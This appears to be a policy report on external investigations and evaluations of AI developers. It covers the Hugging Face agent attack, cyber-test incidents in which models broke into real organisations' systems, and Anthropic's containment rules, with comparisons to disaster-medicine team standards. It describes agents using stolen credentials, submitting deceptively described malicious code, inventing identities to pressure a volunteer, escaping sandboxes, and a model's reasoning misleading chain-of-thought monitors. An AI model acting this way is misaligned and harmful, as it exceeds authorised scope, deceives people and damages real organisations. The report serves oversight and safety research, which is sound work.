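Three people working for six days have at most 18 person-days on site. Divided evenly, the 1,300 transcripts would come to about 72 per person per day, or one every eight minutes in a ten-hour day. The actual schedule was tighter, because about 1,000 transcripts were new to the team on its last visit, when it had only six person-days left. Each person would have had to read about 170 a day.

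Most transcripts were also extremely long, often many millions of tokens. OpenAI redacted the exact figures, but if the average was three million tokens, or roughly 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read one transcript. Reading them all would take 195,000 hours, which is nearly a century of full-time work.

Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the researchers did not have time to check fully. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers expect that other errors remain. They think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but that they could not have done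 a similar investigation in six days without AI.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they could not rule it out. Using another developer's model would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI might have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. The two sides could avoid sending transcripts to a competitor by running an openly available model on the host's machines, if they set it up before the visit.

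The investigation also provides some of the computing figures that the written proposals lack. The team used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits, or about $22,000 per person-day and $300 per transcript. The total falls within Brundage and colleagues' range for a whole AAL-1 audit. At an average of three million tokens per transcript, one pass through the full set would take about 98 minutes under the first usage limit and 10 minutes under the last. The difference mattered because the researchers kept finding new things to search for and so needed many passes.

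OpenAI's cybersecurity filters interfered with the analysis at first, so the company gave the team access to GPT-5.6 Sol without them. The transcripts did not show when each action took place, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated them instead, and OpenAI looked up 20 exact times to test the method. Those estimates were accurate to within a few minutes, but some of the others may be hours off. A host that records the time of every action would save investigators this work.

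### METR's list of what an investigation needs

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly. The table compares METR's list with what the team got at OpenAI.

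| METR's list | At OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only; no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | Transcripts with raw chains of thought, covering a little over 90% of the message-board activity |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
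| Automated searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| For deeper work, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, within four weeks |

The team got nearly all the access to records and staff that METR lists, but almost nothing that would help explain why the agents behaved as they did. Three topics in METR's proposal were out of scope: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The last is probably the most useful for preventing another attack.

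METR allowed for narrower investigations that give the public basic facts quickly, and this was one of them. OpenAI was still conducting its own investigation at the time, so demanding months of work on training data would probably have delayed publication well beyond August. But a quick investigation is a first step only if someone follows it with a full one.

Lack of access to the model is the hardest gap to fill later. OpenAI said that after the incident it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model, which even its own researchers could no longer use. Apollo's parity rule, which gives external teams the same access as internal ones, would therefore not have helped. Locking away a model that had just attacked another company was sensible, but investigators might have learned a lot by running it in a secure environment. OpenAI could still allow this if it has kept the encrypted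 weights. A deployment protocol could require the host to preserve any model involved in a serious incident. It could also state who may run the model and under what supervision.

### Disputes over independence

Critics argued online that nobody should call the investigation independent. OpenAI had set the dates, agreed to only seven questions and selected the first batch of evidence, and it could remove any non-public information from the text. It could also choose not to invite the same people again. A commenter on METR's four-company report saw the same imbalance there: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Some critics wanted laws forcing companies to admit investigators after a sufficiently serious incident.

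Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when its data proved inadequate, and that without the investigation the public would have had only OpenAI's version of events. Greenblatt called OpenAI's provision of staff and data "an excellent precedent". He was one of the investigators, so he is not neutral, but some of OpenAI's actions support his view. When a test showed that its data was incomplete, OpenAI repeated the test, confirmed the result and supplied the missing data.

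The critics have a stronger case on the text of the report. The team sent OpenAI six versions between 1 and 21 August and received four rounds of comments. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI's comments led them to correct errors and to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's report, METR said Anthropic's publication review had not changed METR's conclusions or tone. The team's private report on the attack contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed the team to publish 30, so the team paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases.

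Wijk and colleagues also admit that they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their findings, and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report indicates it. Readers have to trust them on this, because only the team and OpenAI know what OpenAI removed.

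The team was free to analyse the evidence and published conclusions that were embarrassing for OpenAI. It had less freedom over what to investigate and which details to print. The investigation was also not an audit. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on 26 August, the same day as the team's. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was out of scope, so the team's work does not confirm what OpenAI wrote.

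### What participants' accounts cannot show

No second team investigated the attack on different terms, so nobody knows what longer access or a wider scope would have revealed. The three visits allow a limited comparison, because the same people worked with 30% and then over 90% of the relevant activity. The researchers' earlier drafts are private, so outsiders cannot see which conclusions changed or how serious the early mistakes were. By the last visit they also had more time and computing power, and had learned from the first two, so better data may explain only part of the improvement.

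The accounts also give little detail about how much work the hosts had to do. While dealing with the attack itself, OpenAI staff had to talk to the team, assemble three sets of transcripts, repeat the sampling test and comment on successive drafts. The team thanked them for making time during "an unusually busy period", but neither side published how many hours this took. Nor did the four companies say how long their staff spent on METR's assessment.

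Engagements that fail are even harder to study. When a company refuses access or silently leaves an exercise, there is usually no report. The published cases therefore come from companies that agreed to take part and stayed to the end, and they probably make such work look easier than it is. To correct for this, external teams could publish how many companies they approached, how many refused and how many left, without naming them.

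Nearly all the evidence here also comes from one organisation, METR, which has worked with these companies for years, has systems for protecting their secrets and can afford to refuse their money. Anthropic and OpenAI might be much less willing to answer two dozen questions or hand over a thousand transcripts for a team they had never met.

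## Failures in externally run test environments

An external team can run an unsafe test environment even when several of the organisations it examines know it well. Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, had OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as clients and raised $80 million in September 2025, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026). In 2026, models from those three companies and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during tests that Irregular ran.

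### A connection left open by mistake

The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in 141,006 evaluation runs where Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had found three incidents by the next day. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, gives the details.

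All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because Anthropic wanted to measure their full ability. Anthropic told them in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it was online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look.

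| Model | How it left the exercise | Effect | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | The fictional company shared its name with a real website | It reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data | No, though it recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | It published malicious software on a public site, expecting the fictional company to install it | 15 real systems ran the software, and the model got into a security company's systems | No; it decided that it was still in a simulation |
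| Internal research model, one run | It could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others | It broke into one company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the company was real |

Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so occasional spot checks would almost certainly have missed them. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had a 4% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to check about 55,000.

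Preparing for METR's outside investigation improved Anthropic's own investigation before METR started work. In August, while gathering material for METR to examine, Anthropic's staff found a set of transcripts that the July review had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further cases as serious as these four.

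### The same environment at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that its models had also reached the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models had also been told they were offline, and one had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. In early August, Meta disclosed a case that Irregular attributed to the same problem with its environment.

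Google's three cases date from May, but it confirmed them only on 18 September, seven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed its way past a password in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Gemini stopped each time after recognising that the company was real. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had thought the cases did not warrant public disclosure because they had not harmed the companies.

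Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the public had mistaken one supplier's fault for four companies losing control of their models. This correction to the count is fair, and it also points to a risk for hosts that share an evaluator, since one bad setting can affect them all at once.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, posted in August, traces the problem to a single test scenario and deals mainly with the clash over a fictional company's name. But Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario, and that only the Opus 4.7 incident involved a clash of names. All three involved the open connection, so the Mythos 5 incident could still have happened if Irregular had only renamed the fictional company.

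### A connection opened on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

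In the most serious case, an agent invented identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI's staff noticed the activity when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. They had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation. They ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert, but by then the behaviour had gone on for three days.

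Some task prompts were also faulty and led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. That may have encouraged it to look outside that scope, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

The open connection also made the test less reliable as a measurement. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left online. The runs were therefore not independent, so the ten bad ones are not ten separate pieces of evidence about how often models behave this way.

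No model broke out of its sandbox in the AISI case or the Irregular cases. OpenAI's agents did break out of theirs before the Hugging Face attack, by exploiting an unknown flaw. A stronger sandbox would have helped in that case, but it does little good if someone has left the connection open or opened it deliberately.

### How the parties divide responsibility

Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection, and that either could have caught it by checking the environment beforehand or watching the logs. Anthropic approached the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Irregular accepts that it chose the unlucky name and that its environment was unintentionally online. It plans to agree and document the set-up of each test more clearly with its customers.

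The cause of the misunderstanding is less clear. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for the tests, which typically ran with internet access, but OpenAI says its tests were meant to be isolated. If the source is right, Irregular may have assumed that internet access was normal while the AI companies wrote prompts for an isolated environment. A one-page description of the set-up, signed by both sides, would probably have exposed the difference.

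Responsibility also depends on how far the models were at fault. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that judgement in September, after re-running parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. In these re-runs, Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. A host therefore cannot blame the whole failure on its supplier, even when the supplier set up the environment.

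In the UK case, AISI attributes the incident partly to its own choices. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider that judgment quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI and Anthropic had both let AISI test their models with the cyber filters off.

### What the incidents cost

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July and had resumed external ones by 31 August, so the external pause lasted at most 39 days. That is far longer than the notice that outside evaluators often get before a release. It paused internal cyber evaluations only briefly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company also:

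- suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, some of them for longer;
- built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person;
- moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes;
- checked recent internal evaluations for similar faults, and found several wrong settings but no resulting break-ins.

Anthropic doesn't say how many hours any of this took. It says it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but that effort grew out of a security drive that began in April, so it isn't a measure of the work these incidents required. Anthropic says the earlier drive missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

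Irregular had to disable the affected test, go through its logs and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, according to a person cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

### Anthropic's rules for partners

On 31 August, Anthropic published practices for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It had already asked every one of them to adopt these practices, which apply in full to partners that run cyber tests with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents. Anthropic says it also follows the practices internally.

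| Practice | What it could have caught | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access by default, with a check before every evaluation | The open connection at Irregular | Misuse of a connection that a team opens on purpose |
| A review of the sandbox's settings, then a supervised attempt by the model to escape | A flaw like the one OpenAI's agents exploited; perhaps also the open connection | Faults that appear after the check |
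| Confirmation that each task is solvable | AISI's faulty prompts | Agents that misbehave on solvable tasks |
| Scope written as instructions | Opus 4.7's belief that the real company was a permitted target | Models that disregard the instructions |
| Live monitoring that ends a run | Every one of these cases, once the model acted outside its scope | An outside action that finishes before the monitor reacts |

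For the Irregular cases, the isolation check is the most valuable because it would have prevented all of them. It permits a connection only to the model itself, and the keys to the model must stay outside the sandbox. A partner that needs internet access must work with Anthropic to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its scope. AISI could not have met that condition in July because it had no live monitor.

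For the escape test, the partner tells the model to stop and report if it gets out. The test takes place offline, ideally inside another sandbox, so that a successful escape does no harm.

The rule on wording takes little effort to follow but is easy to overlook. If a prompt says "You do not have internet access" and that is wrong, the model has a reason to treat real systems as fake. The instruction "You should not access the internet" applies whether or not the connection is open. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

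Instructions need to cover permitted actions as well as targets. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but it didn't specify what the agents were allowed to do with the internet.

Live monitors should follow the model's actions and network traffic as well as its reasoning, because relying on the reasoning alone would be risky. When Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's chain of thought after a run, Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat its environment as simulated, and they missed the incident. Anthropic says its live monitors catch such behaviour reliably.

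Irregular also recommends rechecking fictional names before each run, because people constantly register new websites. A tester could avoid the problem by using a web address ending in ".test", which nobody can register, but the model might then recognise the exercise as a test.

### Cost and exclusion

These checks take time that external teams often don't have. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. If the checks hypothetically took 24 hours, they would use a third to half of that time. In a test lasting 20 business days, one day of checks would use only 5%. The objection that checks take too long is therefore strongest where hosts already give teams too little time, and hosts can address it by providing the model earlier.

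It is hard to monitor cyber tests without interrupting harmless runs. Irregular says these tests consist largely of behaviour that looks suspicious, so ordinary security tools flag what the model is supposed to be doing. It says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If a monitor wrongly stopped 1% of harmless runs, it would interrupt about 100 of them in 10,000 runs to catch at most one real incident.

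In a sealed environment, a simple rule avoids most of this by treating any attempt to connect to anything other than the model as a breach. If the test allows internet access, someone has to judge which connections are legitimate. Small teams could therefore probably afford to follow the rules for offline tests, but eventually only governments and well-funded firms might be able to run tests with internet access.

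Tests need internet access to answer some questions. Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for them. Under Anthropic's rules, the company whose model is being tested has a say in whether a test can go online. If the company refuses, its model may look safer than it is. The team should at least be able to publish the refusal and the company's reasons. An outside mediator of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose could settle disputes.

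The rules are probably more than a pretext for keeping testers out. AISI, itself an evaluator, announced similar changes on 4 August, nearly four weeks before Anthropic published its list. AISI will require a justification for internet access, monitor tests live and check that tasks are solvable. Anthropic also leaves the monitoring to the evaluators, so they needn't let the host watch their tests.

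Other evaluators had called for new standards before Anthropic's list appeared. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, told Semafor that following every existing best practice might not be enough. Irregular promised a white paper on safe cyber testing. OpenAI said it would review its terms for outside tests and bring evaluators, developers and national institutes together to discuss shared practices.

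In August, Anthropic "asked" partners to commit to the practices, but in September it described them as requirements that partners "must meet" before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It plans to refine the requirements with partners and write companion rules for organisations that use Mythos 5 outside evaluations. A small team that cannot meet the requirements alone could use a sandbox that a larger evaluator has already checked.

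## How other fields prepare hosts and visiting teams

Anthropic wrote its rules for partners after models had broken into real systems. Disaster medicine was in a similar position after the January 2010 earthquake in Haiti, and its organisers have since had more than a decade to revise their rules. Like external AI teams, foreign medical teams arrive at short notice, work on someone else's territory while the host's staff are overstretched, and need the host's permission to be there.

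### Medical teams in Haiti

Within days of the earthquake, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2010) was asking arriving teams to bring all their own food, water and equipment, which was too late for teams that had already packed.

*The Regulation and Management of International Emergency Medical Teams*, a 2017 study supported by the Red Cross federation (IFRC) and the World Health Organization (WHO), describes one of the worst cases. A South American government sent a medical team to Haiti on one plane and its field hospital on another, but the second plane never took off. The team had no equipment and spoke no French, so other Spanish-speaking teams had to help it. Small teams often chose their own sites, and some took over health buildings with little consultation. The director of the General Hospital in Port-au-Prince had to share his premises with dozens of teams. Some refused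 to take instructions from the health ministry or to let Haitian staff into the areas they occupied.

Nobody seems to know how many teams came. WHO's *Classification and Minimum Standards for Emergency Medical Teams* (2021) puts the total at nearly 300, but the Health Cluster, a coordinating group for aid agencies, registered 390. The ministry also required teams to register with it, but only 46 did.

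Since 2003, WHO and PAHO guidelines had recommended that a foreign field hospital be fully working within 24 hours. *Classification and Minimum Standards for Foreign Medical Teams in Sudden Onset Disasters* (Norton, von Schreeb and colleagues, 2013) cites research on 77 such hospitals in five disasters. None met the 24-hour target, and only one was working before the third day. Publishing the standard had little effect when nobody checked whether teams could meet it.

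### Classification and self-sufficiency

Norton and colleagues wrote the first edition of WHO's standards, which sorted teams by the services they could provide. The 2021 edition has five categories.

| Type of team | Service | Minimum capacity | Time to start work after arrival | Minimum stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mobile | Outpatient care in several places | 50 patients a day | 24 hours | 2 weeks |
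| 1, fixed | Outpatient care at one site | 100 patients a day | 24 hours | 2 weeks |
| 2 | Surgery and inpatient care | 20 beds; 7 major or 15 minor operations a day | 24–36 hours | 3 weeks |
| 3 | Complex surgery and intensive care | 40 beds, at least 4 intensive-care beds; 15 major or 30 minor operations a day | 36–48 hours | 4 weeks |
| Specialised | One service, such as rehabilitation, usually inside an existing hospital | Varies | Varies | Varies |

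A health ministry that accepts a Type 2 emergency medical team knows it will get at least 20 beds and an operating table. AI developers have no such guide to red teams. A red team could be two people with a chat window or 20 people who need thousands of parallel runs, and the host may not find out which until the team arrives.

The 2013 standards also include a one-page form on which a team states its capacity, its staff numbers, how soon it can start and how long it can stay. One column lists what the team needs on site but will not bring, such as water, fuel, transport or security. An accompanying rule requires teams to be self-sufficient "unless agreed otherwise before deployment", so a team has to state any exceptions while the host can still refuse or prepare for them.

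Almost no medical team can bring enough fuel, because it is difficult and risky to transport in bulk. IFRC and WHO cite a recommendation that the host take responsibility for fuel from the start. A large field hospital, which can use more than 10,000 litres of water a day, may draw on local water but must bring the means to purify it. After the 2011 tsunami, Japan told foreign teams to bring their own interpreters.

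For an external AI team, the model is like the fuel, because only the host can supply it. The invented four-person team with the 20-day plan could fill in a similar form:

| Entry | Answer |
|---|---|
| Work offered | Tests of hacking ability; attacks on safeguards |
| People | Four, including one cybersecurity specialist |
| Workload | 50 tasks, each run ten times per round; three rounds |
| Length of stay | 20 business days |
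| Team brings | Tasks, scoring rules, harness and sandbox |
| Team needs | Helpful-only and release versions, visible chain of thought, 20 runs at once, a liaison |

A host that could allow only five runs at once would see the problem before signing. The two sides could then agree on a smaller test or a longer visit.

### Checking teams before they leave

At first, WHO's classification relied on what teams said about themselves. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, five teams declared themselves Type 3, and the coordinators reclassified four of them as Type 2. IFRC and WHO also quote researchers who found that some search-and-rescue teams described themselves as "heavy rescue teams" but arrived with fewer people than that label requires.

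WHO now has other experts check the teams that want to work abroad, a system that draws on the experience of INSARAG, the International Search and Rescue Advisory Group. The process has eight steps:

1. The team applies for a particular type.
2. It assesses itself against the standards.
3. WHO assigns it a mentor.
4. The team fixes the gaps by training staff and writing procedures.
5. It presents its evidence, and the two sides decide whether it is ready for inspection.
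6. Outside experts visit and check it.
7. WHO adds it to an international register for five years.
8. The team goes through a new check to stay on the register.

The mentor is useful because a new team gets help meeting the standard before anyone decides whether it has passed. Small AI evaluators that struggle with security requirements could benefit from mentors too. Brundage and colleagues have proposed an accreditation programme for AI auditors, with several tiers, certificates for particular specialities, and a separate body that could withdraw accreditation. An established evaluator could mentor a newcomer, though Brundage and colleagues do not say that every AI auditor should have a mentor.

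### What the host prepares

Only the government of the affected country can accept or refuse a medical team, even one registered with WHO. A team offers its help and should travel only after the government has accepted. On arrival, the team registers, gets permission to practise medicine and receives a site and a role. It then reports regularly, often daily at first, and hands over its work before it leaves.

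The host needs to prepare as well. WHO expects a country to have laws that cover medical teams, a named contact, staff who know how to coordinate visitors, and procedures that it tests regularly. Some of these measures save a lot of time. In Nepal, the health ministry waived the usual licensing process and gave foreign medical staff renewable 30-day permission to work after they submitted copies of their passports and licences, a covering letter and a form. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, containers of medical supplies reportedly waited up to two months in port during the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

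An AI developer can do much of the equivalent preparation before it chooses an external team. It can decide which background checks it will accept, set up accounts that expire automatically, and name the person who can approve requests for another model version. It could also rehearse with its own staff playing the visitors, which would show whether the accounts work.

WHO also recommends that coordinators visit teams once they have settled in, to check whether each team is at the right site, provides the services it declared and has a departure date, and to ask what help it needs. An AI host and an external team could hold a similar meeting a few days into a test. They could then catch problems before the report is drafted, such as the team having the wrong model version or being unable to run enough tests.

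### Teams that cannot be self-sufficient

The Ebola outbreak in West Africa put the rule on self-sufficiency under strain. At the start, Médecins Sans Frontières was the only international team with field experience of the disease, and most others had trained for injuries and surgery. WHO, a UN mission and major donors therefore offered far more support than usual, and the two sides divided the work roughly as follows:

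| The team provided | WHO, the UN mission and donors provided |
|---|---|
| At least 25 to 35 people who could run a treatment centre | The centre itself |
| Daily logistics, accommodation and administration | Transport from the airport and funding, if needed |
| Plans for staff who became infected | Training in infection control and Ebola treatment |
| Recruitment and management of local staff | Laboratory services, contact tracing and safe burials |
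| Reports on cases | Fuel, water, waste disposal and medical supplies |

Cuba sent 256 health workers on different terms. They were the first team WHO had deployed that did not meet its self-sufficiency criteria, and a memorandum with Cuba's health ministry made WHO responsible for supporting them directly. The team's leaders said it treated about 2,000 patients. But few of the available trainers spoke Spanish, and in many cases the Cubans could not take part in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. One centre simplified its patient charts to crosses and numbers so that the Cubans could use them.

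This is a better model for AI than the ordinary rule, because every external AI team depends on its host for something essential. A group of biologists might know which answers from a model would be dangerous but have no secure computers or engineers. A host or a larger evaluator could supply these under a written division of work. The Cuban case also suggests going through the daily tasks one by one beforehand, since even a team of excellent specialists can be unable to read the forms.

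### Evidence that the medical system works

Ecuador is the most encouraging case. WHO and PAHO trained its health ministry to coordinate medical teams eight days before an earthquake struck in 2016. The ministry sent out its own teams, worked out what was missing and asked for two more Type 2 teams. It declined most of the Type 1 teams that offered to come. Because it was prepared, the ministry could refuse help it did not need, which Haiti's ministry had been unable to do.

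In Nepal, about 98% of foreign medical teams registered on arrival, but only 12% had registered before leaving home. Teams had to register in several places, including with the army, at the airport and with the ministry, and coordinators needed three days to work out who was in the country and where. In the Philippines in 2013, some teams had to register at both a UN desk and a government desk 100 metres away. AI developers could easily repeat this duplication if their legal, security and research departments each ask a team for the same information.

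None of this shows that patients fared better because of the standards. In the 2017 study, seven officials, each from a different country, rated how well their country had assigned teams to sites and roles, on a scale from 0 to 9. Haiti got 4 and the Philippines 7, but each score is one person's opinion, and the disasters were very different. The earthquake in Haiti had also destroyed much of the capital and badly damaged the health ministry. WHO's medical-team staff supplied the accounts of Nepal and Ecuador, so they were partly judging their own system.

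Better paperwork also can't make up for distance. In Nepal, about 75 search-and-rescue teams with almost 2,500 people saved 16 lives. One Indian team saved 11 of them and a Chinese team saved three, probably in part because they had a shorter journey. External AI teams that hear about a release at short notice have a similar problem. A standing embedded team is more like a rescue team from a neighbouring country, since it already has its accounts and knows whom to ask.

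### Which checks need a public body

Medical teams come to help their host, but when visitors come to check the host's safety, someone also has to decide whether they should work for the government or for a private organisation. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looks at how this works in nine cases, nearly all in the United States. Three are the certification of aircraft, the authorisation of radio devices and the approval of medical software. Another three concern cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, government contractors and electricity grids. The rest are audits of company accounts, the monitoring of financial securities and, in the EU, audits of large online platforms.

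The researchers split each audit into designing the check, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies tended to do more of this work when the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain and a failure could badly harm outsiders. They also did more in industries with only a few large companies. In aviation, they are heavily involved in all three tasks. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

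Advanced AI resembles aviation on most of these points. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors could handle black-box tests and audits of a company's governance and security, under public oversight. The researchers estimate that a public body in the EU or the US might need hundreds of staff for this, but they call the figure a rough first approximation.

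The study describes how these industries divide the work but doesn't measure which arrangement catches the most problems. It assumes that a system works well when the auditors' strengths match the industry's conditions. Government teams may be open to political influence, as the concerns about CAISI's independence show, and they can run unsafe tests, as AISI's July incident shows. METR, a private non-profit, has done some of the most sensitive work inside AI companies, the kind that Stein and colleagues would give partly to governments.

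Two of their recommendations to developers would fit into any deployment protocol. A host can share access in stages, giving a new team deeper access once it has handled the first stage well. The host can also commit, before the audit, to specific actions if the results cross certain thresholds. The developers made no such commitment for METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude.

### Where the comparisons fail

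A health ministry that invites surgeons wants them to treat as many patients as possible. An AI developer may prefer a team that finds nothing wrong, so it has a reason to refuse the most demanding teams. Copying WHO's rule that the host alone decides who comes in would not solve that problem. In aviation, a manufacturer that won't let the regulator examine a new aircraft can't expect to get it certified. Most external AI teams have no comparable power, and a contract can't fully replace it, because the host can decline to sign. Stein and colleagues want regulators to guarantee access for public bodies and researchers.

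A medical team can treat people without asking anything of its host, but an AI team that asks for nothing beyond ordinary access is limited to black-box testing, however good its tools are. The medical rule of self-sufficiency is therefore useful for an AI team's equipment, staff and security, but would be harmful if a host used it to justify withholding documents or engineers' time.

The most serious difference is how fast AI changes. A medical team can stay on WHO's register for five years because surgery changes slowly, but AISI's decision to allow open internet access became unsafe much sooner as models improved. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, after a change to the model, the software around it or the way people use it. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to treat it as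 lapsed when those conditions change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance at regular intervals, do extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change at any time.

The same distinction applies to approving teams. A host could reasonably accept an evaluator's background checks and confidentiality training for a year or more, but it should check the sandbox again before every test.

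## Agreements between AI companies and external teams

Most contracts between AI developers and external teams are secret. Some terms became public in September and October 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their offices and then had to negotiate what those evaluators could see and publish. No law gives evaluators these rights, so they have only the ones in their contracts.

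### The September pledges and the evaluators' conditions

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days, saying assessors should have "editorial independence".

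Later that month, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but contains nothing about how evaluators should work. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". If a company refused to provide a particular model version, an evaluator could cite the accord, but no clause in it would settle the dispute.

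In an open letter, evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The existing AEF-1 standard also sets a minimum time, in many cases 20 business days. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

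Anthropic announced its terms the next day. OpenAI had not yet presented a plan for embedded evaluators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. OpenAI had hosted the three-week exercise on its monitoring system, and METR reported on 22 October that the testers had found several previously unknown weaknesses. But OpenAI had pledged to admit a team that stays, which the exercise did not provide.

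### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators would see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks, with the aim of narrowing the gap between what the company and outsiders know about its systems.

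Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which Reuters described on the day of the announcement:

| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Enough for a narrow investigation | More information | Close to an employee's |
| Anthropic's approval before publication | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Redactions | Anthropic can refuse the whole text | Anthropic can require some; the evaluator can dispute them publicly | Similar to the second tier |
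| Example | SecureBio | | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review. This arrangement is still an improvement on 2024. That year, a member of SecureBio wrote in a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that the group wanted to test models before release but, without a government mandate, had to depend on each company to arrange it.

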